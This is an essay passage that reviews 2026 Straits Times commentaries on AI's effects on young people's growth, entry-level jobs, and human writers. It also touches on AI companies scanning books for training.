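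Schools came back into the discussion in 2026, but the main concern was no longer pupils cheating with chatbot-written essays, as it had been in 2023. In *AI can help young people, but it can’t help them grow up*, published in The Straits Times on 31 August 2026, Jayanth Nagarajan worried that young people who relied too heavily on AI would miss the struggles that shape them. Nagarajan thought pupils would lose out even if their schools allowed them to use it. At the time, the government was rolling out a five-year plan for young people, universities were rethinking how they assessed students, and employers were reconsidering the jobs they gave to beginners.

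He is surely right that some things have to be lived through. Deciding which struggles are worth keeping is harder, since earlier generations also learned from tedious work that nobody misses. Entry-level jobs are a difficult case because young people cannot choose to learn from jobs that employers no longer offer.

On the same day the paper also ran *The human writer is becoming an endangered species*, in which Chew Hui Min, one of its writers, asked what space remained for people who write (Chew, 2026). She had learned from social media that she ought to be outraged that AI companies were buying millions of books, some of them rare, and scanning them to train their models. She was rather wry about the outrage, and suggested that with so many podcasts, TikTok videos and very short dramas competing for attention, writers should perhaps be tickled that anyone was still reading.

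These commentaries are a small sample of what the paper published on AI, and academics are probably over-represented because universities repost their own staff's articles. The emphasis changed over time, though not sharply, since a teacher was already wondering about her job in April 2023. Chew's column also points to a problem that has little to do with AI, which is that some readers had already left books for video. Payments from AI companies might compensate authors for the use of their books, but they would not bring those readers back.
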